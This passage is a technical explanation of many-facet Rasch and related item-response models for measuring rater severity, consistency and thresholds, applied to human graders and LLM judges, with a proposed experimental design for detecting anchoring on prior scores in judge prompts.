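The MFRM extends a model for right and wrong answers that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a person of ability $\theta$ attempts a question of difficulty $\delta$, the log-odds of a right answer are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \theta - \delta.$$

Ability and difficulty share a scale, measured in logits. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that the Rasch formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second competitor.

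Two people's log-odds of answering the same question correctly differ by $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, whatever the question's difficulty. Rasch's followers call this property specific objectivity. If the model fits, two people can therefore be compared even if they answered different questions.

Essay scores have more than two levels. In 1978 David Andrich extended the model to rating scales by applying Rasch's formula to each step up the scale, with a threshold $\tau_k$ for the step from score $k-1$ to score $k$.

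Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, added the rater. Adams and Wu (2010), in *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, explain what was new. Earlier models treated a score as the result of a person meeting a single "agent", such as a test question. Linacre recognized that the agent often has several parts, and when somebody grades an essay, these include the writing task and the rater. Each component that can move the score is a facet and gets its own term:

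$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k.$$

- $\theta$ is the quality of the text.
- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the criterion. For example, high marks for evidence may be harder to earn than high marks for grammar.
- $\rho$ is the severity of the rater, with negative values for lenient raters.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for the step from $k-1$ to $k$.

A researcher can add more facets, such as the condition under which a prompt was shown.

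The formula describes one step at a time, but the probability of each score follows from it. Write $\eta = \theta - \delta - \rho$. Then $P(1) = P(0)\,e^{\eta - \tau_1}$, and $P(2) = P(1)\,e^{\eta - \tau_2} = P(0)\,e^{2\eta - \tau_1 - \tau_2}$, and so on up the scale. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines $P(0)$. On a scale from 0 to $K$, the result is

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\left(k\eta - \sum_{m=1}^{k}\tau_m\right)}{\sum_{h=0}^{K}\exp\left(h\eta - \sum_{m=1}^{h}\tau_m\right)}.$$

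The Rasch model requires ordered categories, so it suits a judge's scores from 1 to 5. To apply it to a reward model, a developer would first have to divide the continuous rewards into bands.

### One text and three raters

Suppose a text has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the scale runs from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. For a severe rater with $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta$ is 0.5, so the log-odds of the three steps are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Starting at 0 for the lowest score and adding each step in turn gives 0, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5 for the four scores. Their exponentials are 1, 4.48, 7.39 and 4.48. Dividing each by their sum, 17.35, gives the probabilities in the first row of the table.

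| Rater | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe ($\rho = 0.5$) | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 1.88 |
| Average ($\rho = 0$) | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 2.22 |
| Lenient ($\rho = -0.5$) | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 2.48 |

The average rater is equally likely to give a 2 or a 3, because $\eta$ is exactly at the third threshold.

The severe and lenient raters differ by 0.60 points on this text. On an excellent text with a quality of 4, they would differ by only 0.05 points, since both would nearly always give a 3. Adding a fixed number of points to every score from the severe rater would therefore overcorrect scores near the top of the scale.

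Averaging raw scores also assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues) gives the example of a scale with the labels "Needs Improvement", "Satisfactory" and "Excellent", where the two steps may differ in size. The MFRM instead estimates the thresholds between categories from the data.

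### Estimating quality and severity together

In practice, a researcher has only the scores and must work back to the qualities, severities and thresholds. The usual method is joint maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the recorded scores as probable as possible. For a rater $j$, this leads to the condition

$$\sum_n x_{nj} = \sum_n E_{nj},$$

where $x_{nj}$ is the score that the rater gave text $n$ and $E_{nj}$ is the expected score under the model. The best estimate of severity is the one that makes the rater's expected total equal the actual total. The same condition applies to every text and every criterion.

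A computer program starts with rough guesses of each rater's severity and each text's quality, then adjusts them repeatedly. If a rater's actual total is lower than expected, the program raises that rater's severity. The expected total depends on which texts the rater scored, so a rater who scored weak texts is not mistaken for a harsh one. Likewise, a text scored by harsh raters has a lower expected total, so the program rates it higher than a text with the same total from lenient raters.

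Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) point out that these totals are sufficient statistics. Once the totals are known, the pattern of individual scores adds nothing to the estimates, though it still matters for checking whether the model fits. One consequence is that a text with top marks from every rater has no finite quality estimate, because a higher value always fits better.

The data also do not determine where zero is on the scale. Adding 1 to the quality of every text and 1 to the severity of every rater leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts usually fix zero by setting the average severity and the average criterion difficulty to 0 and making the thresholds add up to 0. A rater with a severity of 0 then has average severity for this panel. The model cannot detect harshness that all the raters share, and it cannot measure severity at all if there is only one rater. A developer who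 wants to know whether an LLM judge is harsher than people needs human scores in the same analysis.

Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen human judges rated 287 candidates on 15 items, scoring each item from 0 to 3. The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. One candidate scored 25 points and another scored 33, but their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 because the first had harsher judges. A pass mark of 30 would have failed the first and passed the second, despite their nearly equal estimated abilities. For most candidates the correction made little difference to their rank, and the rank correlation between raw scores and estimated abilities was 0.976.

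The consequences were larger in the TestDaF, a German language exam, where the severities of 29 writing raters spanned 4.26 logits. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) converted the estimates into fair scores, which are the scores that a rater of average severity would be expected to give, such as the 2.22 in the table above. Two candidates both had an average raw score of 4.50, but their fair scores were 4.85 and 4.03. The second candidate had drawn two very lenient raters. Using fair scores would have changed the writing level of 183 candidates (13.5%), lowering it for 140 of them.

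### Why raters must share texts

The model can compare raters only if shared texts link them. Suppose judges A and B score texts 1 to 3, while judges C and D score texts 4 to 6. With the thresholds used earlier, the first group of texts averages 1.50 and the second 2.22. The table gives three sets of estimates, in logits, that fit these averages equally well.

| Explanation | Quality of texts 1–3 | Severity of A and B | Quality of texts 4–6 | Severity of C and D |
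|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts 4–6 are better | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D are more lenient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Some of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

In every row, quality minus severity is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, so the probability of each possible score is the same across rows. Average severity is also 0 in every row, so fixing the origin does not help tell the rows apart, and neither would more ratings from the same design.

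A program will still print an answer, but Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for Linacre's Facets software, explains that this is one of infinitely many equally good solutions. The missing link does not affect the fit statistics or standard errors, so they cannot be used to detect it. Comparisons within each group remain valid. In another example from the manual, Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, pairs of judges rate separate groups of scientists, and nobody can tell whether Betty came top because she was the best or because her judges were lenient.

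The remedy is to have some raters score texts from both groups. If judge A also scores text 4, the expected score is 2.22 under the first explanation, 1.50 under the second and 1.88 under the third. Individual scores vary by roughly 0.8 points by chance, so one score is not enough to decide between the explanations, but a few dozen shared texts would be enough.

Raters don't all have to score the same texts, as long as a chain of shared texts connects them. In the histotechnology exam, no two judges rated the same answer, but three judges each scored five of a candidate's 15 answers. The combination of judges changed from candidate to candidate, and the judges rotated through the items. Linacre and colleagues warn against having each judge score a single item for every candidate, because a low average could then mean either a hard item or a harsh judge. A developer would make the same mistake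 by using one LLM judge for grammar and another for evidence.

If nobody can collect more ratings, the analyst has to add an assumption. The analyst can assume that the groups of texts are equally good on average, which is reasonable if the texts were assigned to raters at random, or that the groups of raters are equally severe. *Judging Plans and Facets* notes that anyone who compares raw scores already assumes that all raters are equally severe.

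Several LLM judges are easy to link because each can score every text. Links are more likely to be missing between models and people. If people scored last year's essays and a model scores this year's, a rise in the average could come from better essays or a more lenient rater. Having the model also score a sample of last year's essays would distinguish between these explanations.

### Checking the fit

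The estimates are useful only if the ratings behave roughly as the model predicts. The main check on a rater compares the squared difference between actual and expected scores with the variance $V$ that the model predicts for each score. There are two versions:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{(x_n - E_n)^2}{V_n}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum_n (x_n - E_n)^2}{\sum_n V_n}.$$

Both should be close to 1. In the earlier example, the severe rater's expected score was 1.88, with a variance of 0.73. A score of 2 would add 0.02 to the sum in the outfit formula, and a score of 0 would add 4.8.

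Outfit is more sensitive than infit to isolated unexpected ratings. Suppose an average rater gives a 1 to the excellent text with a quality of 4. The model predicts a variance of 0.05 for that score, so the rating contributes 78 to the sum. Among 100 ratings, it raises outfit by about 0.8 and infit by about 0.05, assuming a typical variance of 0.7 for the others. A high outfit with a normal infit therefore suggests a few odd ratings rather than a generally erratic rater, and somebody should read those ratings.

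Values well above 1 mean that a rater's scores vary more than the model predicts, and values well below 1 mean that they vary less. Linacre suggests 0.5 and 1.5 as the limits, while other researchers prefer 0.7 and 1.3. In the TestDaF writing exam, about a quarter of the raters were below 0.7 and none were above 1.3. Eckes attributes the low values to either centrality or halo, and the statistic alone cannot distinguish between them.

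Fit statistics compare each rater with the rest of the panel. If every rater avoids the ends of the scale, the estimated thresholds move apart to fit that pattern, and each rater's fit looks normal. A panel of similar LLM judges could therefore share a bias that this check doesn't detect.

Another statistic, separation reliability, estimates how much of the variation in severity is real and how much is estimation error:

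$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated severities}}.$$

A value near 1 is desirable for texts because it means the scores distinguish good texts from bad ones. For raters it is undesirable, since it means they differ reliably in severity. Eckes found a value of .98 for the writing raters, despite their extensive training.

With LLM judges, reliability may be high even when the judges differ only slightly in severity. If each judge gives 10,000 scores, the standard error of its severity is about 0.01 logits. A standard deviation of 0.05 logits between judges then gives a reliability of almost .95, yet a difference of 0.05 logits moves the expected score in the earlier example by less than 0.04 points. It is better to report the spread in score points as well.

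A rater who fits the model well may still be more severe on some criteria than on others. Eckes tested each combination of rater and writing criterion and found that 38% deviated significantly from the model's predictions. A single severity per rater was therefore a simplification, and a fair score based on it would not correct for a rater who was harsh about grammar and lenient about content.

### What the thresholds reveal

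Thresholds normally rise from one step to the next. If they don't, some category is never the most likely score. With thresholds of −1, 1 and 0, for example, that category is 2, because a 2 is more likely than a 1 only when $\eta$ is above 1 and more likely than a 3 only when $\eta$ is below 0. Analysts call such thresholds disordered and often respond by rewriting the rubric or merging categories.

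Disordered thresholds can also come from one rater's habits. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno told a student to give a 1 or a 5 to more than half of a set of essays. That rater's estimated thresholds were 1.68, 0.50, −0.32 and −1.86, the reverse of the normal order. Another student, told to favor 2 and 4, had thresholds of −1.89, −0.20, −0.77 and 2.86, where only the two thresholds on either side of 3 are out of order.

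The model needs a separate set of thresholds $\tau_{jk}$ for each rater $j$ to detect habits like these. Centrality then shows up as thresholds that are unusually far apart. If a rater of average severity has thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the text with a quality of 1 has a 9% chance of a top score instead of 41%. The expected scores for texts with qualities of −1 and 1 are 0.67 points apart, compared with 1.44 for the ordinary rater.

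Linacre and colleagues estimated separate thresholds for each judge in the histotechnology data, where severe judges had used the score 2 more often than expected and lenient judges had used 3 more often. This improved the judges' fit but barely changed the candidates' order, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of estimates. Estimating the extra thresholds also requires enough data. One judge had given a single 0 in 160 ratings, which is very little evidence for placing that judge's lowest threshold.

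### Raters who are less consistent than others

The MFRM allows for severe and lenient raters but assumes they are all equally consistent. Suppose a careful rater and an erratic one are equally severe. The careful rater gives one text a 3 and another a 1, and the erratic rater does the opposite. The MFRM gives both texts the same quality estimate because their totals are the same. Most people would trust the careful rater more and prefer the first text.

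Uto and Ueno's generalized model gives each rater a consistency $a_j$ and each task a discrimination $a_i$, which measures how sharply the task separates strong work from weak:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = a_i a_j\,(\theta - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}).$$

If $a_j$ is close to 0, quality has little influence on the score. Halving the severe rater's consistency in the earlier example raises the chance of a 0 from 6% to 13%.

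They compared it with a version of the graded response model, which describes the probability of reaching a score or exceeding it, rather than of each single step:

$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \sigma\big(a_i a_j(\theta - b_{ik} - \rho_j)\big).$$

This model includes consistency, but all raters share the thresholds $b_{ik}$, so it cannot represent one rater's centrality.

For the comparison, 34 university students wrote essays on four tasks and graded each other's work. The researchers repeatedly drew 5 or 10 random ratings per student, estimated each student's ability from them, and correlated the estimates from different draws.

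| Method | 5 ratings | 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.597 | 0.723 |
| Graded response model | 0.620 | 0.754 |
| MFRM with rater-specific thresholds | 0.617 | 0.764 |
| Generalized model | 0.651 | 0.774 |

The generalized model did best, but with 10 ratings it was only 0.010 ahead of the MFRM with rater-specific thresholds. The comparison also overstates how well all three models would do in practice, because the researchers estimated the raters' characteristics from the full data. A developer with only five ratings per text would know much less about the raters.

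In simulations with known true abilities, the generalized model's advantage was clearest when many raters were poor. When 60% of raters were both erratic and prone to overusing certain scores, its estimates correlated 0.98 with the true abilities, compared with 0.96 for the MFRM with rater-specific thresholds.

The extra parameters are hard to estimate, so Uto and Ueno used a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior distribution for each parameter, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data. Even so, with 30 people, three tasks and five raters, the typical error was 0.09 for severity but 0.39 for consistency. With 100 people and five tasks, the consistency error fell to 0.13.

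Raters can also be consistent without being careful. The researchers told three raters to grade each essay within 15 seconds, expecting them to be erratic, but the raters' grading did not appear inconsistent in the model. They may have consistently graded on something quick to judge, such as length or neatness.

### The Rasch reply

Defenders of Rasch's model argue that adding a consistency term gives up the property that made the model worth using, which is that comparisons between texts don't depend on the rater. Under the MFRM, the log-odds for two texts differ by $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, whoever the rater is. With the extra term, they differ by $a_j(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, so the gap depends on the rater. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that ability then no longer has a common unit across items, or here across raters. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) likewise states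 that models with varying discrimination lack measurement invariance, the property that results don't depend on which raters or items happened to be used.

On this view, a poor fit is evidence of a problem with the ratings. An erratic rater needs retraining or replacing, and adding a parameter to the model to account for the erratic ratings only hides the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a successful use of this approach by Truong and colleagues, who looked for questions in nine AI benchmarks that violated the model's predictions. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty, for example because the answer key was wrong.

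The opposing view, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls descriptive, is that a model should fit the data. Discarding whatever does not fit loses information about which items and raters discriminate well. Enough deletions can make even random data fit.

How to handle misfit depends mainly on whether the ratings can still be changed. A developer who finds an erratic LLM judge can rewrite the prompt or switch models and score everything again, so treating misfit as a warning makes sense. Once a set of human labels is finished, it is too late to retrain the annotators, so giving less weight to the erratic ones is more practical.

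### When ratings depend on each other

All the models so far assume that scores are independent once quality, severity and the other terms are accounted for. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, explain why this assumption fails when several raters score the same answer. Two ratings of one essay provide less information about a student's ability than ratings of two essays, because both ratings depend on how that one essay turned out. Treating them as independent makes the standard errors too small.

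The same mistake is easy to make with AI benchmarks. Ten judges scoring one answer can establish how good that answer is, but not how good the model that wrote it is in general. The hierarchical rater model deals with this by first relating a person's ability to an ideal score for each answer, and then relating that ideal score to the score each rater gave. In simulations by Song and colleagues, it estimated ability more accurately than a standard model without rater effects, but it had an advantage because they had generated the ratings from it.

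Ratings can also depend on the order in which a rater gives them. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, extend the generalized model to allow for this. In their model, a rater's severity can vary from one subject to the next, and part of that variation can come from the subject rated just before. If the previous subject had quality $\theta_{t-1}$, the average shift in severity is

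$$c_j\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

A positive $c_j$ means that rater $j$ judges the next subject more harshly after a good one, as if comparing the two, while a negative value means that the rater becomes more lenient. The model also lets raters' ability to discriminate between subjects change as they gain practice or get tired.

Mignemi and colleagues call $c_j$ an anchoring effect, but it depends on the estimated quality of the previous subject, whereas the anchoring discussed so far depends on a number that the rater saw. A rater who ignored all earlier scores but still compared texts would show the effect.

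In a test of the model, 100 people each rated ten odors for qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. The table gives the WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data, and lower values are better.

| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Generalized MFRM | 11,158.7 |
| With severity that varies by odor, and other extensions | 9,659.8 |
| With order effects as well | 9,646.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from letting severity and difficulty vary from odor to odor, and order effects added very little. Some raters' estimates of $c_j$ were above 1 or below −1, but even their 95% intervals included 0. The evidence of a practice effect was stronger, since discrimination rose by about a quarter between the first odor and the eighth or ninth.

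Ten odors per person are too few to measure a carry-over effect well. An LLM judge could rate thousands of texts in many different orders, which would give much more precise estimates. The effect can only occur when the judge scores several texts in one conversation, because nothing carries over between separate calls.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, an older approach, divides the variance of the scores into parts due to the texts, the raters, and the interactions between them. Suppose one randomly chosen rater scores each text, and 60% of the variance comes from the texts, 15% from differences in severity, and 25% from everything else. Averaging the scores of four raters, chosen separately for each text, cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the texts account for 60/(60 + 10), or 86%, of the variance. Such calculations help in deciding how many raters to use. Eckes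 cites Hoyt and Kerns's meta-analysis of 79 generalizability studies, in which raters and their interactions with the people they rated accounted for 37% of the variance on average. But as Song and colleagues note, the theory gives information about the test as a whole, while rater models describe individual raters. A generalizability analysis could show that prior scores in the prompt account for a tenth of the variance in a judge's ratings, but not whether a low prior score raises or lowers them.

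## How can anchoring be measured with a facet model?

A many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) can measure anchoring if it treats the prompt condition as a facet. It then estimates how much harsher or more lenient each judge becomes when the prompt contains a number. This use is a proposal, since no published MFRM seems to include a facet for a prior score or a reference score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a recent application to LLM judges, has facets for the summary, the rater and the criterion, but not for the prompt. Mignemi and colleagues' model includes an "anchoring effect", but that effect does not depend on a number in the context.

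### Adding the prompt condition

The extended model for judge $j$ and prompt condition $c$ is

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho_j - \kappa_c - \varphi_{jc} - \tau_k.$$

The new term $\kappa_c$ is the average effect of the condition across judges, and $\varphi_{jc}$ is how far judge $j$ departs from that average. Positive values mean harsher scoring. The analyst sets both terms to 0 for the plain prompt, which contains no number, so $\rho_j$ is the judge's severity with that prompt. In every other condition, the values of $\varphi$ add up to 0 across judges.

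Both terms are necessary. If a number makes one judge 0.4 logits harsher and another 0.4 logits more lenient, $\kappa$ is 0, and only $\varphi$ shows that the judges reacted.

The severe rater in the earlier example scored a text on a scale from 0 to 3. If a number in the prompt makes this rater 0.4 logits harsher, it multiplies the odds of each step up the scale by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67.

| Prompt | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Expected score |
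|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 1.88 |
| With the number | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% | 1.58 |

If a text needs a 2 to pass, its chance of passing falls from 68% to 54%. The same 0.4-logit shift would lower the expected score of an excellent text with a quality of 4 by only 0.04 points, because that text would nearly always get a 3. An analyst who compared raw scores might conclude that the number affects only middling texts, even though the rater's severity changed equally for both texts.

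One judge is enough to estimate a condition effect, because the estimate compares that judge's own ratings across conditions. Measuring severity requires other raters for comparison.

### Differential rater functioning in language tests

Language testers have long used interaction terms like $\varphi$ to check whether a rater is harsher on some groups of students or some criteria than on others. *Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment* (Khamboonruang, 2023) applied the method to an English exam at a Thai university. Three teachers graded essays by 42 students from the three classes they taught, using five criteria. Not every teacher graded every essay, but their grading overlapped enough to link the teachers.

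The analysis first fitted an ordinary MFRM with facets for students, teachers and criteria. It then looked for combinations, such as one teacher and one class, in which the scores were higher or lower than the model predicted. The two less experienced teachers were more lenient than expected with their own students and harsher than expected with each other's.

The usual fit statistics did not reveal this. All three teachers had acceptable infit values, and only 28 of the 520 ratings differed from the model's predictions by more than the conventional limit. An LLM judge could likewise fit the model well overall and still be influenced by a number in the prompt.

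Every student belongs to one class, so the students' ability estimates already include any general difference between classes. Khamboonruang therefore treated class and gender as "dummy" facets, fixing their main effects at 0 and estimating only their interactions with the teachers. Prompt conditions avoid this problem because a researcher can show the same text in every condition and estimate $\kappa$ directly.

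Other studies add the time of the rating to the model. *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching* has a facet for the occasion on which supervisors rated apprentice teachers. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) gives each rater a separate severity for each period and assumes that severities in neighboring periods are related. An analyst could treat neighboring prior scores the same way, since a judge will probably be about as severe when shown a prior score of 2.0 as when shown a 2.1.

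### Separating harshness from pull

A condition effect of 0.4 logits doesn't show whether the judge became harsher in general or moved its score towards the number. To find out, the analyst can replace $\kappa_c + \varphi_{jc}$ with a part for the presence of a number and a slope for its value:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho_j - \tau_k + h_j + b_j\,(a - s_0).$$

Here $a$ is the prior score and $s_0$ is the judge's average score for the same text with the plain prompt. A negative $h_j$ means harshness, as in the earlier formula for prior scores, but $h_j$ is now in logits. The slope $b_j$ is the pull, in logits per point of difference between $a$ and $s_0$.

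The table shows the severe rater's expected score for the same text under three explanations.

| Prior score | Harshness only ($h=-0.4$, $b=0$) | Pull only ($h=0$, $b=0.4$) | Both ($h=-0.2$, $b=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1.88 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| 2.88 | 1.58 | 2.16 | 1.88 |

All three explanations predict the same rating when the prior score is 0.88. Their predictions diverge as the prior score moves away from 0.88 in either direction, so the experiment needs a range of prior scores.

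The slope $b$ can be converted from logits into points. Near a given score, a change of one logit moves the expected score by roughly the variance of the ratings, which is 0.73 for this rater. A $b$ of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a weight $w$ of about 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.29, close to the 0.27 estimated earlier for GPT-4.1 on one summary.

Pull also narrows the gap between good and bad texts, so a low prior score should lower the scores of good texts more. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a hint of this when they checked for ceiling effects. The drop in their judges' scores was 0.21 points smaller for each point of distance between a text and the top of the scale. If pull were the only cause, that figure would be an estimate of $w$. But a ceiling effect predicts the same pattern, and once the researchers allowed for differences between judges and types of text, the estimate was 0.30, with an interval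 from −0.05 to 0.65.

A model with separate discrimination for each prompt can represent this narrowing directly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a graded response model in which all versions of a prompt $p$ share the quality $\theta$ of each text, but each has its own discrimination $\alpha_p$ and thresholds $\beta_{pk}$:

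$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk})\big).$$

If a number pulled all the ratings towards it, $\alpha_p$ would fall. If the number made the judge harsher, the thresholds would rise. Choi and colleagues tested only typos, line breaks and synonyms, so their experiment doesn't show whether numbers have either effect.

Their summary measure of prompt consistency would also fail to detect harshness. It compares, across prompts, how much texts with the same score vary in quality. If one version of the prompt lowers every score by one level, texts that shared a score still share one, so the measure would show perfect consistency. Anyone who uses this model to look for anchoring should also compare the thresholds.

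A straight slope can miss some reactions to the prior score. A judge might be strict only when the prior score is below the pass mark. Estimating a separate $\kappa$ for each prior score would show this as a jump at the pass mark. Another judge might give more 2s to good and bad texts alike after seeing a 2, so its average severity might not change. Detecting that requires separate thresholds for each condition. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* found a related problem in human ratings, where a model that ignores differences in a rater's severity between score categories gives biased estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds.

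### Designing the experiment

Every judge should score every text in every condition. If a judge saw some texts only with a prior score and others only without one, a low average could come from weak texts or from the prior score, just as quality and severity are confounded when raters are unlinked. The texts should also range from poor to excellent, because a high prior score can't raise the rating of a good text much.

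The conditions can follow the experiments proposed earlier for judges and reward models. One condition uses the plain prompt, and the other three each add a line to it. The first added line mentions an earlier score without giving it, the second is the same line with a score drawn at random from the whole scale, and the third contains a random ticket number.

Each judge should get its own randomly drawn prior score. Mignemi and colleagues prove that when raters are influenced by the previous subject, having just seen the same subject changes how closely two raters agree on the next one. A shared prior score could have the same effect. If two judges are both pulled towards the same 3.5, they will agree more closely, and their agreement will look like evidence about the text.

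The researcher should call each judge several times per text and condition, in separate conversations, but extra calls are no substitute for extra texts. Suppose the effect of the number has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ between texts, and repeated calls on one text have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. With $N$ texts and $R$ calls per text in each of two conditions, the standard error of the average effect is

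$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{NR}}.$$

More calls shrink only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.5 points, the results are:

| Texts | Calls per text and condition | Calls per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.113 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.039 |

Ten times as many calls on the same 20 texts barely help, while ten times as many texts cut the standard error by two-thirds.

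Ordinary Rasch software treats every call as independent evidence, so its standard errors are misleading in this design. A better method is to draw texts at random with replacement, keep all the ratings of each text drawn, refit the model, and repeat perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on the choice of texts.

Kapetanovic and colleagues computed the interval for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's drop in score by resampling texts. If they had treated the model's 8,000 calls per condition as independent, the interval would have been about a ninth as wide.

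Llama-3.2-3B returned a usable score in all three conditions for only 5,807 of 8,000 sets of calls. A Rasch model can be fitted with missing ratings, but its estimates may be biased if a judge's calls fail more often on texts it would have scored low. Researchers should therefore report the failure rate for each condition.

### Why real prior scores give the wrong answer

Anchoring is hard to measure from the thousands of judgments a running system has already made with real prior scores in the prompt, because those scores depend on quality. Good drafts tend to get high scores from both judges, even if the second ignores the first judge's score.

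Suppose the quality of the texts has a variance of 1, and each judge's score equals the quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Even if the second judge never sees the first score, regressing its scores on the first judge's gives a slope of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so the second judge appears to move halfway towards the first score.

The compliance system described earlier is a real example. GPT-4.1 repeated about two-thirds of the older classifier's mistakes even without seeing its labels, presumably because messages that are hard for one model to classify tend to be hard for another. Someone who had only the records with the old labels in the prompt might have attributed every repeated mistake to the labels. When wrong labels were chosen at random, GPT-4.1 agreed with only 11.4% of them without seeing them, and with 18.7% when they were in the prompt.

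Adding a term for the quality of each text does not separate anchoring from quality if each text appears only with its own prior score. The model estimates quality from the same ratings that the prior score may have distorted. If a prior score that is too high raises every judge's rating, the model attributes the increase to the quality of the text.

Ratings from a plain prompt would help, since they estimate quality without the influence of the prior score. Even then, low prior scores would belong mostly to weak texts, so a judge that ignored the score but became stricter with weak texts whenever the prompt mentioned a revision would appear to follow the score. Only prior scores assigned at random are independent of the text.

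### Reversing the order of the questions

The closest published application to LLM raters changes the order of the questions instead of adding a number. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine LLMs ten questions about each of 70 social-media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. They then repeated the questions in a largely reversed order, so that the question about genocide came first.

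They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each LLM's severity separately for each of the two orders. In the notation above, the difference between the two severities is $\kappa_c + \varphi_{jc}$. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

Reversing the order made most of the models more severe. The effect was statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.5 and Grok 4.1, which also had the four lowest scores of the nine models on a general capability index. The odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, or 0.27 to 0.61 logits. An odds ratio of 1.84 lowers a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two adjacent categories to 35%.

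Anchoring on earlier answers may not explain this shift. A model that has just denied that a comment calls for genocide might be less likely to call it insulting, but both prompts told the models to write their answers in the original order, with sentiment first. A model that followed this format had the same earlier answers to anchor on both times, unless it had worked through the questions in its reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B also shifted, although it is not a reasoning model.

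The reversed prompt left the last two questions in place. It also dropped an example that explained what dehumanizing a group means, so the two prompts differed in more than question order. Removing the example could have made the models less likely to identify dehumanization, although this affects only one of the ten questions.

The significance tests may understate the uncertainty. Each model answered once per comment and order, and the Rasch model treats the ten answers about one comment as independent. Resampling the 70 comments would probably give wider intervals.

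A second comparison in the same paper produced an even larger shift. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked each question in a separate call, MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, an odds ratio of 1.88. Anyone using the model with a fixed cut-off would have noticed this change. Sachdeva and Boudol describe the models' severities as largely consistent between the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.854, but a rank correlation measures only whether the models keep their order of severity.

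### A Bayesian regression for automated graders

A regression can estimate the same effects without the Rasch model's restrictions. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe such a framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. It treats each score as a category on a continuous hidden scale, divided by cutpoints $c_k$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} \leq k)}{P(\text{score} > k)} = c_k - \eta.$$

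The position $\eta$ is a sum of effects that the analyst chooses, such as those of the grader, the model that wrote the answer, and the question. To test whether a judge favors answers from its own model family, the analyst can add an interaction between the grader and the model that wrote the answer.

Dubois and colleagues test whether graders prefer longer answers by giving each grader its own slope for the difference in length between two answers. An analyst could adapt this model to anchoring almost without change by replacing the difference in length with $a - s_0$, the difference between the prior score and the judge's own. The slope then measures the pull toward the prior score, and a separate term for the presence of a number measures harshness.

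Pull fits more naturally into this framework than into a strict Rasch model. Under the MFRM, the difference in log-odds between two texts is the same in every condition, but pull moves good and bad texts by different amounts. A defender of Rasch's approach would see this violation as a reason to discard the ratings made with a number in the prompt, whereas a regression estimates the size of the violation.

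The framework is also hierarchical, which helps when there are few texts. It assumes that the judges' slopes come from a common distribution, so it uses data from the other judges to help estimate the slope of a judge with little data. The drawback is that it also pulls the estimate for a truly unusual judge towards the average.

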